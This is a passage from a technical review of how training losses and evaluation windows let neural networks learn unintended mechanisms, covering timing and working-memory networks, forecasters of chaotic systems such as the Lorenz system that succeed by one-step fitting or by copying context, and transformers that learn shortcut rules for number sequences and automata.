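A single network can change its mechanism as it learns. Kurtkaya and colleagues followed a rank-2 network with a 150-millisecond delay and a learning rate of 0.01. After 40,000 rounds of training it had a line of slow points. By round 67,000 the line was bending into a curve, and by round 130,000 it had become a limit cycle. Anyone who stopped training early would have reached a different conclusion about how the network solves the task. The researchers explain that this learning rate is close to the boundary between the two mechanisms. That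 fits the toy models, in which steps of a certain size are too large for a slow point but small enough for a limit cycle. Because this is only one network, it serves mainly as an illustration.

To classify the unrestricted networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues let each one run for another nine trial lengths after the trial and measured whether its activity kept repeating. Because this procedure detects repetition but not slow points, they put every network that had learned the task and didn't repeat into the slow-point group, even if it relied on some other kind of transient. They accept that larger networks may have other mechanisms available. The nine additional trial lengths are also an evaluation window, so a loop that took longer than that could look like a steady state.

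The criterion for having learned the task was also narrow. It covered only accuracy and reliability during the response period, so a network that began responding too early could have met it. The training loss penalised early responses, but the classification alone does not show how many networks still made them.

### Is either solution a shortcut?

The delayed activation task has no requirement for what should happen after the response, so neither solution is a shortcut until someone sets one. If the designers want a switch that turns on and stays on, the slow-point model works and the limit-cycle model fails at 150 milliseconds. If they want a regular rhythm, the limit-cycle model works and the slow-point model fails. If they want one response followed by silence, both models fail.

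If something resets the network after every trial, the difference between the two mechanisms never matters. Something similar may happen in brains. Kurtkaya and colleagues point out that connections in the brain can reorganise between the start and end of a trial, which could make the two mechanisms impossible to tell apart in practice. They call mechanisms that match inside the trial and differ outside it an "equivalence class".

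The distinction between transients and attractors doesn't settle the question either. The concern with the counting networks was that they might be using a transient in place of an attractor. Here the limit cycle is an attractor, so it would pass the disturbance test from the first section, even if the designers regarded every response after the first as a mistake.

An engineer building a timer probably wants only one delayed response, but it is less clear that a neuroscientist modelling a mouse that licks a spout does. According to Kurtkaya and colleagues, such experiments often give the reward or punishment as soon as the animal has responded, with no waiting period afterwards. Adding a waiting period can look like a minor change to the procedure, but in the simulations it changed the mechanism. A limit cycle in a trained network may therefore reflect the task more than the brain.

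### Longer delays and noisier inputs

Stating the goal more fully doesn't always show which mechanism is the shortcut. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) studied a task that plainly requires memory and found that two reasonable tests favour opposite mechanisms.

Their networks receive two noisy signals based on handwritten digits, each followed by a delay, and then must output the sum. Errors count only during the delays and the final response. During each delay, a readout of the network's activity must hold a constant value that represents the digit. Training repeatedly adjusts the readout weights by least squares and feeds the readouts back into the network, instead of using gradient descent on all the weights.

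A constant readout does not require constant activity, because one neuron can become more active as another fades. Ghazizadeh and Ching therefore stopped trials at the end of a delay and let the networks run on with no input for ten times the normal trial length. They sorted 1,524 networks by the result:

| Mechanism | Networks | Activity when the delay continues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | stays at the pattern that holds the memory |
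| Indirect fixed point | 534 | drifts to a fixed point that is the same for every digit |
| Limit cycle | 182 | joins a repeating loop |
| Mixed | 105 | goes to a fixed point or a loop, depending on the input |

The loss covered each delay in full, yet 47% of the networks fell into the indirect and limit-cycle groups, which did not store the digit in an attractor. Stroud and colleagues, who used a different task and training method, had found attractors when their loss covered the whole delay. Scoring every step of a delay evidently doesn't guarantee an attractor in other setups.

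In the indirect networks, activity moves along slow paths toward the shared fixed point, and the memory lasts only while it is on its way there. Ghazizadeh and Ching think the limit-cycle networks work in much the same way, with the loop helping to create the slow paths rather than storing the digit. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a similar combination, in which activity slows near slow points during the delay and joins a limit cycle much later. A network can therefore have both slow points and a limit cycle, although Kurtkaya and colleagues' classification assigns each successful network to only one group.

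Ghazizadeh and Ching first made the delay longer than it had been in training. The direct networks were unaffected, even at five times the normal length. The indirect networks kept the digit until the delay had roughly doubled and then gradually lost it.

Next they added distracting noise to the first digit, and the ranking reversed. The indirect and limit-cycle networks still worked when the variance of the noise was more than ten times that of the signal, while the direct networks failed after a modest amount. This is surprising because people usually credit attractors with removing noise. But noise that arrives with the digit can build up and push the activity into the wrong attractor's basin, the set of states from which activity flows to that attractor, and the error then persists. An indirect network has no competing attractors, so its activity can't get stuck in the wrong one.

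Both solutions have a low training loss, but the indirect one fails when delays are longer and the direct one fails when inputs are noisy. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would call whichever solution failed it a shortcut.

The noise result is limited because the noise came with the first digit rather than during the delay, when the pull of an attractor should help most. Strong initial feedback from the readouts mostly led to direct fixed points, while weak feedback led only to the indirect and limit-cycle solutions, so feedback strength might explain some of the direct networks' fragility. Comparing direct and indirect networks with equally strong feedback would help separate the effect of the mechanism from that of the feedback.

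## Forecasters of chaotic systems that are right for one step or by copying

In the memory tasks, designers could compare the output with a target at any moment, however late. This doesn't work for chaotic systems, because even an almost perfect model eventually gets the exact state wrong. Researchers therefore judge long forecasts by their statistics, such as how often the system visits each region. Networks trained to predict only the next step can fail this test even though they predict that step accurately. A program that copies old data can do well on the statistical test without modelling the system.

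### Why exact forecasts run out

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, yet two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different futures. Its *Lyapunov exponents* measure how fast small gaps between states grow or shrink. Each variable adds one independent direction in which states can differ, and each direction has its own exponent, which is positive if gaps grow and negative if they shrink. If λ is the largest exponent, a typical gap of size d grows to about d × e^(λt) after time t. The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is how long a small gap takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

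The standard example is the system that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

With the usual values of σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the state of the Lorenz system circles one of two lobes, switches to the other at irregular moments, and never repeats. The Lyapunov exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 time units. An error of one millionth in the starting state grows to 10, comparable to the size of the attractor, after about 18 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about 8 more time units.

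Scoring the late part of such a forecast point by point would favour the wrong model. Suppose a variable has a variance of 1. A flat line at the variable's average describes none of the motion, yet its expected squared error is only 1. A perfect model that started from a slightly wrong state eventually produces a forecast that is practically independent of the truth. Its expected squared error is then 2, because the forecast and the truth both vary.

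Long-run statistics avoid this problem. In many chaotic systems, including Lorenz's, almost every starting state leads to the same averages over a long enough run, so a model can be wrong about the state at step 10,000 and still get those averages right.

### One accurate step, the wrong attractor

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on the Lorenz system one step at a time. Each network takes a state and outputs its rate of change, and a standard numerical method turns this into the state 0.01 time units later. If F is the true one-step map and G is the network's version, the training loss is the average over the training points of

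‖G(x) − F(x)‖²

The evaluation window is therefore a single step, less than a hundredth of a Lyapunov time. The networks were trained on 10,000 points along a trajectory and tested on 8,000 more. On the test points, the simplest network's predicted rates of change were off by less than 5% on average. But when it ran freely from a random starting state, it didn't trace out the Lorenz attractor.

The researchers trained a second set of networks to match the derivatives of the map as well:

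‖G(x) − F(x)‖² + w‖DG(x) − DF(x)‖²

Here w is a weight, and DF(x) is the *Jacobian*, a 3 by 3 table of how much each variable of the next state changes in response to a small change in each variable of the current one. The results below cover three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest of the three; a ResNet; and a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which processes its input as a combination of waves.

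| Network | Training loss | Wasserstein distance | Error in Lyapunov exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | one step | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| MLP | one step and derivatives | 0.68 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | one step | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| ResNet | one step and derivatives | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| FNO | one step | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| FNO | one step and derivatives | 1.31 | 0.051 | 0.97 |

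The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one trajectory would have to move to match the distribution of the other. Matching derivatives improved every measure for every network, but which networks look good depends on the measure. The plain ResNet and the derivative-trained FNO look about equal if we compare only where their trajectories went, with Wasserstein distances of 1.36 and 1.31, but their errors in the exponents are 10.85 and 0.051.

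Park and colleagues list Lyapunov exponents of 0.87, 0.01 and −4.82 for a network trained on the plain loss. The first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, is nearly right, and almost all the error is in the third. The Lorenz system's exponents must add up to −(σ + 1 + β), or −13.67, the rate at which any small volume of states shrinks. The network's exponents add up to −3.94. It had learned how the system stretches small gaps between states, but its pull towards the attractor was much too weak.

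A network trained with the plain loss, which measures only values, can have accurate values but bad derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10.

The geometry of the Lorenz attractor also makes the third exponent hard to learn. Gaps in the contracting direction shrink by a factor of about two million per time unit, so the attractor is extremely thin in that direction and the training points hardly differ along it. They therefore provide little evidence of how strongly the system pulls back a state that has left the attractor. The strength of this pull matters in a free run, because the network's own errors keep pushing the state off the attractor. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Park and colleagues found that including data from before the trajectory had settled onto the attractor did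 not fix the statistics.

The comparison between the two losses is a little unfair, because the derivative-trained networks received nine extra numbers for each training point, calculated from the true equations, which someone with only measurements would not have. The experiment is more useful for diagnosing what the plain loss leaves out than as a practical training method.

Training on derivatives helped a great deal on some systems but not on all of them. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves with 127 variables in this version, the best derivative-trained network got more than half of the first 64 exponents right to within 10%, while the best plain network got two. But the researchers also tried six maps with one variable, and the plain network's exponent was more accurate in three of them. This may be because a system with one variable has no separate contracting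 direction for a network to miss.

### What the shadowing argument assumes

Park and colleagues explain their results with shadowing. A model's trajectory soon leaves the true trajectory that started from the same state, but another true trajectory, with a slightly different start, may stay close to the model's the whole way. If this "shadow" has normal long-run statistics, the model's trajectory has them too.

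Their proof that a shadow exists requires the real system to be uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that at every point of the attractor, the directions separate cleanly into ones that stretch and ones that shrink, at rates that never fall below a fixed minimum. The model also has to be accurate in both its values and its derivatives at every step of its own free run. A low average error on the training points doesn't guarantee this, since the free run may go elsewhere.

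Even then, the shadow may be an unusual trajectory. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Almost every starting number visits the whole interval evenly, with an average of 0.5, but 0 stays at 0 forever. That is a genuine trajectory of the system, so a model that shadowed it would follow the true rule perfectly but have the wrong average. The argument therefore only works if shadows are typical trajectories.

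In one of the one-variable maps, known as the plucked tent map, this assumption probably fails. The derivative-trained network fitted the map and its slopes well, but its exponent was 0.50 when the true one was 0.32. (The plain network's was 0.58.)

The Lorenz system isn't uniformly hyperbolic, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the main experiment. The theorem's conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates them might still succeed. The table above is the evidence that a network can have a small one-step error and still produce the wrong attractor. Shadowing is a plausible explanation for why derivatives help.

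### Longer training windows and neighbouring points

Park and colleagues tried a longer window as a remedy, scoring the network over runs of k steps. As k went from 10 to 50, the third exponent improved from −5.53 to −9.88 for the MLP and from −4.48 to −10.76 for the ResNet, both still far from the true value of −14.5. The MLP's Wasserstein distance fell from 18.97 with a single step to 1.42 with 50.

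Longer windows help because each step's error passes through the derivatives on its way to the next, so wrong derivatives indirectly raise the loss. But the MLP's third exponent stopped improving at windows of about 40 steps, and its first exponent became slightly too large. Networks trained this way could also reproduce the attractor from one starting state but produce an abnormal trajectory from another, so checking a single free run might have missed the fault. The window can't grow indefinitely because errors and gradients grow exponentially along a chaotic trajectory, which makes training unstable.

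Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, get information about derivatives from measurements alone. For each data point, their method finds nearby data points and looks up where each one went next. The network then has to map this cluster of neighbours to a cluster of the right position and shape, and the loss goes up if it stretches or squeezes the cluster by the wrong amount. The method ignores the very closest neighbours because measurement noise would swamp their distance from the central point.

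They compared the neighbour method with plain training and with DySLIM, an earlier method that penalises differences in the long-run distribution. The tests covered three chaotic systems, with 1%, 5% and 10% noise in the training data. At the higher noise levels, plain training did worse than the other methods on both short forecasts and long-run statistics. DySLIM was slightly better than the neighbour method on the long-run distribution, and the neighbour method was best on the Jacobians and the Lyapunov exponents. On the Lorenz system with 10% noise, the plain network's rates of change were moderately accurate over most of the attractor, but its Jacobians were wrong throughout.

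At 1% noise, however, the plain networks did learn the attractors, which seems to contradict the earlier experiment. Several differences might explain this. Ko and colleagues trained over ten steps instead of one, used 50 trajectories, and began their long-run tests from states on the attractor, where a network is least likely to go wrong. One-step training can evidently produce the wrong attractor, but the evidence doesn't show that ordinary training on short windows usually does. The neighbour method's results may also be slightly better than it would achieve in practice, because the researchers chose its settings (and DySLIM's) using noise-free data, which a user with real measurements wouldn't have.

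### Forecasting by copying

Each network discussed so far was trained on the system it had to predict. A time-series foundation model instead learns from a large collection of series, then forecasts a new one from its recent history, called the context, without further training (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). This is called zero-shot forecasting.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, asked how such models manage to forecast chaotic systems they have never encountered. They had noticed that Chronos, a model from Amazon, often found a place in the context that resembled the most recent values and copied what came next. So they wrote a program that does nothing else. It has no trained weights and works as follows:

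1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Compare them with every earlier run of D values, leaving out the end of the context so that the program doesn't match the recent values with themselves.
3. Pick the run with the smallest Euclidean distance.
4. Output everything that followed this run, up to the end of the context.
5. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied stretch.

Suppose the context is 1, 5, 9, 4, 2, 7, 3, 1, 6 and D is 2. The last two values are 1 and 6, and the closest earlier pair is 1 and 5, at the beginning. The program therefore predicts 9, 4, 2, 7, 3, 1, 6 and then starts again at 9. Every forecast is periodic if it runs for long enough, whereas a chaotic system never repeats.

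The test used 135 chaotic systems with three to six variables, sampled at 30 points per Lyapunov time. Each forecaster received 512 points of one variable and had to predict the next 300, or ten Lyapunov times. The test used 20 random starting points for each system. Copying had lower forecast error and came closer to the true attractor than all the foundation models, including DynaMix, which was designed for dynamical systems.

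A repeat of the experiment with 0.1% noise gives an idea of the margins:

| Forecaster | Valid prediction time (Lyapunov times) | Mismatch with the attractor (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.17 | 0.113 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.173 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.346 |

The valid prediction time is how long the forecast stays within a set error. The KL divergence compares how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each region, and is 0 for a perfect match. This divergence varied a lot between systems, so the averages don't represent many individual cases.

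Chronos comes closest to the copying program, as expected of a model that often copies. The other three models' forecasts tended to shrink towards the average instead. Zhang and Gilpin point out that TimesFM and Time-MoE were trained on squared error, and the flat-line calculation above shows why this loss has that effect.

Chronos does more than copy, though. With short contexts it beat the copying program, partly because it is good at continuing a local trend. Outside the main test, copying had the smallest average absolute error on electrocardiograms, but Moirai and Time-MoE had slightly smaller errors than copying over 50 steps on data from a simulated turbulent flow.

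Copying improves as the context grows, because a longer history is more likely to contain a close match. For an attractor of fractal dimension d (a measure of how fully it fills the space around it), the distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to the context length raised to the power −1/d. To stay accurate for one more Lyapunov time, the match has to be e times closer, which takes a context e^d times as long, or about 7.4 times as long when d = 2.

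### Why a copy has the right statistics

A periodic forecast can closely resemble a chaotic attractor because the copied stretch is a piece of the real trajectory, so it visits the right regions in roughly the right proportions. A distribution also ignores the order of events, so shuffling the points of a true trajectory would destroy the dynamics but leave the KL divergence unchanged.

The forecast length also favors copying. If the best match lies more than 300 points before the end of the context, the copy starts repeating only after the 300-point forecast ends. The limit-cycle networks in the last section also started repeating outside the evaluation window.

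Even much longer windows didn't reliably expose the copying. Zhang and Gilpin extended the forecasts to 9,488 points, more than 316 Lyapunov times, from the same 512 points of context. The copying program must have repeated the stretch it copied at least 18 times. They then correlated each forecaster's estimates of two long-run properties with the true values across systems. For fractal dimension, the correlation was 0.72 for copying, 0.52 for DynaMix and 0.12 for Chronos. For the largest Lyapunov exponent, it was 0.47 for DynaMix, 0.34 for copying and 0.27 for Chronos.

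A copied forecast can have a positive estimated Lyapunov exponent even though a repeating pattern isn't chaotic, because researchers have to estimate the exponent from a finite series. They usually look for pairs of similar moments in the series and measure how fast the values that follow them diverge. A copied stretch of chaos contains many such pairs. Zhang and Gilpin argue that with a long enough context, the estimates for a copy approach the chaotic system's true values.

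Besides copying, a model can pass such a test by relying on random noise. Park and colleagues also trained a model that combines a learned rule with noise, although the real Lorenz system has none. Its trajectories matched the Lorenz distribution well, and its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.84, close to the true 0.9. When they ran the learned rule without the noise, the exponent was −0.44, so the rule by itself was not chaotic.

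Whether copying is a shortcut depends on the goal. Finding similar moments in the past is an established forecasting method in the study of chaos, and it's fine for someone who only wants to predict the next two Lyapunov times of a stable system. It's a shortcut when the goal is to model the dynamics. Zhang and Gilpin say that a foundation model that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. But beating the copying program doesn't show that a model has learned the physics, because the model could be copying more cleverly.

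### One small model, two training losses

A 2026 study connects the one-step networks with the copying program. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix until almost nothing was left. If z is the current state, c is the closest state in the context and c′ is the one that followed c, the next state in the simplest version is

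c′ + α(z − c)

With α = 0, the model jumps to c′ and is a copier. Every trajectory then provably ends in a repeating cycle. (The model exactly matches Zhang and Gilpin's program if each state consists of the last D values.) With α = 1, the model keeps its distance from the context and moves parallel to it. If α is slightly above 1, the distance grows a little at each step until a different context point becomes the closest, and the trajectory can be chaotic.

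Fitting the model to the next step of 54 chaotic systems mostly gave values of α below 1, where the forecast falls back onto the context. Fitting it to the long-run distributions of the same systems gave a median α of about 1.01, on the chaotic side. The largest Lyapunov exponents of the models fitted to long-run behaviour correlated with the true ones at about 0.90, compared with 0.18 for the models fitted to one step. Yet the errors of the two versions did not differ significantly over the first ten steps of a forecast.

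This is the clearest evidence in this section that the training window can determine which mechanism a model learns. The architecture, data and short-term accuracy were the same or nearly the same, and only the loss differed. The result is also more reassuring about long-run statistics than the copying results are, because those statistics led to the right kind of dynamics in a model capable of both copying and chaos. But the model is still crude. As long as the closest context point stays the same, gaps grow by about 1% per step in every direction, whereas the Lorenz system stretches them in one direction and squeezes them hard in another.

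### Tests that a copier fails

A copier depends on the context, so one test is to start the forecast from a state the context doesn't cover. Hemmer and colleagues did this with a two-variable oscillator, using a context that contained only its regular cycle. A real trajectory that starts away from the cycle approaches it gradually. The copier jumped straight onto the context, and the version with α = 1 never converged to the cycle. Refitting α on one short trajectory that started away from the cycle gave a better, though imperfect, approximation of the return to it.

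Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing forecasters on information that no part of the context contains, such as the value of a hidden parameter or the system's behaviour after a change in conditions produces a new kind of motion. For the test to be fair, the forecaster must receive enough information to work out the new conditions, since even a good model would fail without it.

Two simpler checks follow from the algorithm. The first is to forecast more points than the context contains and look for exact repetition, which catches plain copying but not a program that switches between several stretches. The second is to change the last context value very slightly and forecast again. In a chaotic system, the gap between the two trajectories should grow by a factor of e per Lyapunov time. A copier will usually find the same match and produce the same forecast at first, or jump abruptly to a different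 stretch. Like the disturbance test for the two memory units in the first section, this check measures how the system responds to a change, which a distribution can't show.

### Newer forecasters

Most of the foundation models in the copying experiment now have successors. Wang (2026), in *Noise Titration*, tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on several chaotic systems, including versions whose parameters drifted or whose rules switched partway through. On the ordinary Lorenz system, with 336 points of context and 64 to predict, the mean squared error was 54.9 for Chronos-2, 61.4 for TimesFM-2.5 and 1.34 for Wang's own model, Fern. But Fern was trained for the task, while the others forecast zero-shot, so the gap doesn't show that Fern's design is better.

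Wang concludes that the foundation models behave as copiers would, because copying should fail when the system changes. The figures support this only in part. Chronos-2's error on another chaotic system, the Rössler system, rose from 1.04 to 11.0 when a parameter drifted. But on the Lorenz system its error fell from 54.9 to 46.9 with drift and to 42.6 with switching, while Fern's rose. Errors are hard to compare between versions of a system because changing the parameters can also change the size of the motion, which affects squared error. High errors also don't show that a model is copying, since a forecaster whose predictions shrink towards the average would have them too.

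These models do much better on more ordinary data. According to *$t_0$* (2026), a report on a new forecaster, the best foundation models now beat tuned, task-specific methods on public benchmarks. In Wang's experiments, the gap narrowed or disappeared on systems that were not chaotic, and TimesFM-2.5 slightly outperformed Fern on one of them. Wang suggests that copying works well on these systems because the near future resembles the recent past. If so, a high score on such data is weak evidence that a forecaster has learned the dynamics. Wang's tests predate TimesFM-3, which Google published in August 2026, according to the references in *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark.

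## Sequence models that reach the right answer by another rule

The copying forecasters in the last section only approximate the systems they predict. In some sequence tasks, a network can learn an unintended rule that gives exactly the right answer except at the few positions where the rule lacks an input. Chen and colleagues, whose number sequences came up in the first section, studied when transformers learn such rules. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel through a fixed stack of layers, without carrying state from one step to the next. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on any earlier one.

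### Two rules for one sequence

In the earlier example, each number is the sum of the three before it, modulo 127:

q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) + q(t−3)

Subtracting the same rule one step earlier gives q(t) − q(t−1) = q(t−1) − q(t−4), or

q(t) = 2q(t−1) − q(t−4)

In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, the original rule gives the last number as 4 + 7 + 13, and the second rule gives it as 2 × 13 − 2. The second rule also gives 7 (2 × 4 − 1) and 13 (2 × 7 − 1), but it can't produce the 4, which is the first number the network has to predict.

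The second rule is exact wherever it applies, and it combines two numbers instead of three. Chen and colleagues call any such rule with fewer terms a shortcut. If the original rule looks back k places and the shortcut looks back k′, the shortcut misses the first k′ − k predictions. (They call this number the shortcut's delay, which has nothing to do with the delay in a memory task.) For example, the rule

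q(t) = 2q(t−1) + 6q(t−2) + 9q(t−3)

has the shortcut

q(t) = 16q(t−2) + 81q(t−6)

which misses three predictions. Some shortcut exists for every three-term rule in which the oldest number matters. There are only about two million possible triples of numbers, so the sequence must eventually repeat, and a network could in principle copy the value from one full period earlier, as a copying forecaster would.

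### Which rule the networks learned

Chen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on several three-term rules. The training loss covered every prediction, and they measured accuracy separately at each position.

| Predictions the shortcut misses | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | the shortcut, with difficulty learning the original rule |
| 5 or 7 | the shortcut first, the original rule later |
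| 9 or 13 | the original rule, with no shortcut phase |

The loss that remains after the network learns the shortcut may explain this pattern. In a sequence with 20 predictions, a shortcut that misses one gets 95% right, so the network has little room to improve. A shortcut that misses 13 gets only 35% right. But each row of the table uses different rules, which may also differ in other ways that affect learning.

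Where both rules apply, they give the same answer, so accuracy at those positions can't reveal which one a network uses. Chen and colleagues therefore fed the trained networks random numbers that followed no rule, and looked for a formula that reproduced the networks' predictions. If the last four numbers are 5, 60, 10 and 3, the original sum-of-three rule gives 73 (60 + 10 + 3), while the shortcut gives 1 (2 × 3 − 5).

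In this test, the formula for one network, whose shortcut missed a single prediction, matched the original rule at the earliest positions and then changed to the shortcut. A network whose shortcut missed nine predictions made the same change at a later position, even though the accuracy maps for that kind of shortcut had shown no shortcut phase. Only the network whose shortcut missed 13 predictions used the original rule throughout. A network can therefore have learned the original rule and still use the shortcut once the input contains enough numbers.

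The researchers also tried giving the first prediction 40 times its normal weight in the training loss. With 20 predictions, this would raise its share of the total weight from 5% to 68%. The shortcut phase disappeared, and in the network they examined with random inputs, the formula matched the original rule at every position. But learning was slower at later positions, where the shortcut would have been easier.

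Suppressing a shortcut may also remove the only solution a network can find. Chen and colleagues' networks succeeded on four-term rules only where a two-term shortcut existed. On the other four-term rules tested, some networks memorised the training sequences without generalising, and others failed to fit even the training sequences.

### Onset exclusion hides the error

Leaving out the start of a trial helped Brownell avoid giving the counting networks credit for a brief burst, but here the start contains the only evidence of the shortcut. The table shows the scores, excluding lucky guesses, of three hypothetical networks on a sequence with 20 predictions.

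| Evaluation window | Original rule | Shortcut that misses 1 | Shortcut that misses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 predictions | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| First prediction only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All but the first | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Last 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Excluding the first eight predictions, the same number of steps that Brownell excluded, would hide any shortcut whose errors all fall within those eight. Scoring only a late window has the same effect. The average over all 20 predictions includes the error, but a reader who sees only "95%" could easily assume that the model makes occasional mistakes throughout the sequence.

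In one of their harder experiments, Chen and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of two three-term rules without labelling which rule produced each sequence. When at least one rule had a shortcut that missed a single prediction, overall accuracy reached about 95%, but the networks failed at the first scored position. The shortcut may not fully explain this failure, because at the first prediction a network also has the least evidence about which rule applies.

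A disturbance in the middle of a sequence can expose the shortcut without relying on the first prediction. After 5, 60, 10 and 3, the two rules give different next numbers. If the sequence continues with the correct 73, both rules give 86 for the number after that. The shortcut therefore fails once after each disturbance, and the evaluation window has to include that step to reveal it.

Chen and colleagues ran a related test on networks trained with pairs of two-term rules. They supplied six random numbers, then two numbers that followed one of the rules, and asked for the next. Each of the five networks was right at least 98% of the time, so they evidently relied mostly on recent numbers, as intended.

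In another version of the task, a label before each number indicated which rule to use. Four networks trained in the ordinary way followed the labelled rule perfectly on random numbers. Four others had trained with 10% of the numbers hidden, and two of these followed one of the rules only 29% and 59% of the time, even though the test hid no numbers. Hiding numbers during training had apparently led these two networks to use other formulas.

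### Parallel solutions to step-by-step problems

The two-term rule fails at the start of a sequence. Other unintended solutions fail when a sequence is unusual or longer than those in training. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of these solutions. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A light switch is an automaton with two states (on and off) and two inputs (flip it or leave it alone).

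A recurrent network can simulate such a machine by updating its state at each input. A transformer with a few layers can't take a hundred steps in sequence, but it can combine inputs in pairs. Two flips cancel out, and one flip followed by no flip amounts to a flip. Each round doubles the number of inputs that one result covers, so 8 inputs take three rounds and 100 inputs take seven. Liu and colleagues proved that this approach works for every automaton with finitely many states.

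Many automata have an even shallower solution. For the light switch, one layer can count all the flips at once and check whether the count is odd. The researchers proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for a large class of automata, however long the sequence. Tracking the order of five objects as they swap places requires more layers as the sequence grows, unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

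Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. Such a solution can be correct on every input, so it need not be a shortcut in the sense of the first section. Problems arise when a network learns only part of the solution.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" (Liu et al., 2023) reports training transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each automaton. But on the light-switch task, where the network must track whether the number of flips is odd or even, accuracy fell when the proportion of flips changed and the counts were unusual. With an even chance of a flip at each step, about 998 in 1,000 training sequences contain between 35 and 65 flips, so a network that counts flips has little chance to learn whether 20 or 80 is odd or even.

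The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in the same tests. The transformers could match the LSTM if they wrote out the state after every input and attended mainly to recent positions, but this made them work step by step and lose the speed of the parallel solution.

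The number of scored positions also mattered. On the five-object task, Liu and colleagues revealed the correct state at only a random fraction of positions during training. As that fraction shrank, the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, while the LSTM's accuracy stayed high.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, later looked inside trained networks to see which method they used. They trained language models to track reordered objects, then replaced parts of the models' internal activity with activity from a run on a different input. If a network combines inputs in pairs, the stretch of positions that affects the answer should double in length with each layer.

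The networks learned one of two methods. Some combined reorderings in this way, while others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar procedure for the rest. There was no evidence that the networks simulated the sequence step by step. Which method a network learned varied from run to run and sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over other methods.

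### Remembering one bit

The network in a counting task may have been trained on too few counts, a difficulty that a test with only one bit to remember removes. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses sequences of three instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and "read" must be followed by the bit from the most recent write. In the sequence "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read 0", the last bit has to be 0.

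The score counts only the bits after "read", because the others are random. The evaluation window is a set of positions chosen by their content, and it includes every position where memory matters.

During training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", so the latest write was usually about ten instructions back. The researchers then tested the networks on sparse sequences, with 98% "ignore", and dense ones, with 10%. The transformers seemed perfect on new sequences like those in training, but made occasional errors on both the sparse and the dense ones. An LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

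The errors on dense sequences are more surprising because the relevant write is usually only an instruction or two away. A network that could use only its most recent inputs would do well there, so a short memory can't fully explain the errors. The researchers suggest that attention may spread too thinly over many positions or concentrate on the wrong one.

Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences worked best by a wide margin, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detectable errors. Changes to the architecture and training procedure sometimes reduced errors by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably removed them. Revealing the fault therefore required testing on rare sequences and hundreds of thousands of predictions, as well as scoring the right positions.

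### Beyond the training length

Recurrence doesn't guarantee success on longer sequences either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary transformers with recurrent ones, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In the task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap balls in pairs, and the network has to predict who holds which ball at the end. Training used sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with a loss on only the final answer. The recurrent networks applied their block once per swap.

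The table gives the percentage of sequences for which all five answers were right.

| Swaps | Ordinary, 7 layers | Recurrent, 1 layer | Recurrent, 4 wider layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 28.1% | 90.6% | 99.4% |
| 20–40 | 0.0% | 4.6% | 35.1% |

The first two networks both scored 100% on new sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, so the usual test could not have shown a difference between them. An ordinary transformer with 12 wider layers still scored 0% on 20 to 40 swaps. Even the best recurrent networks scored close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

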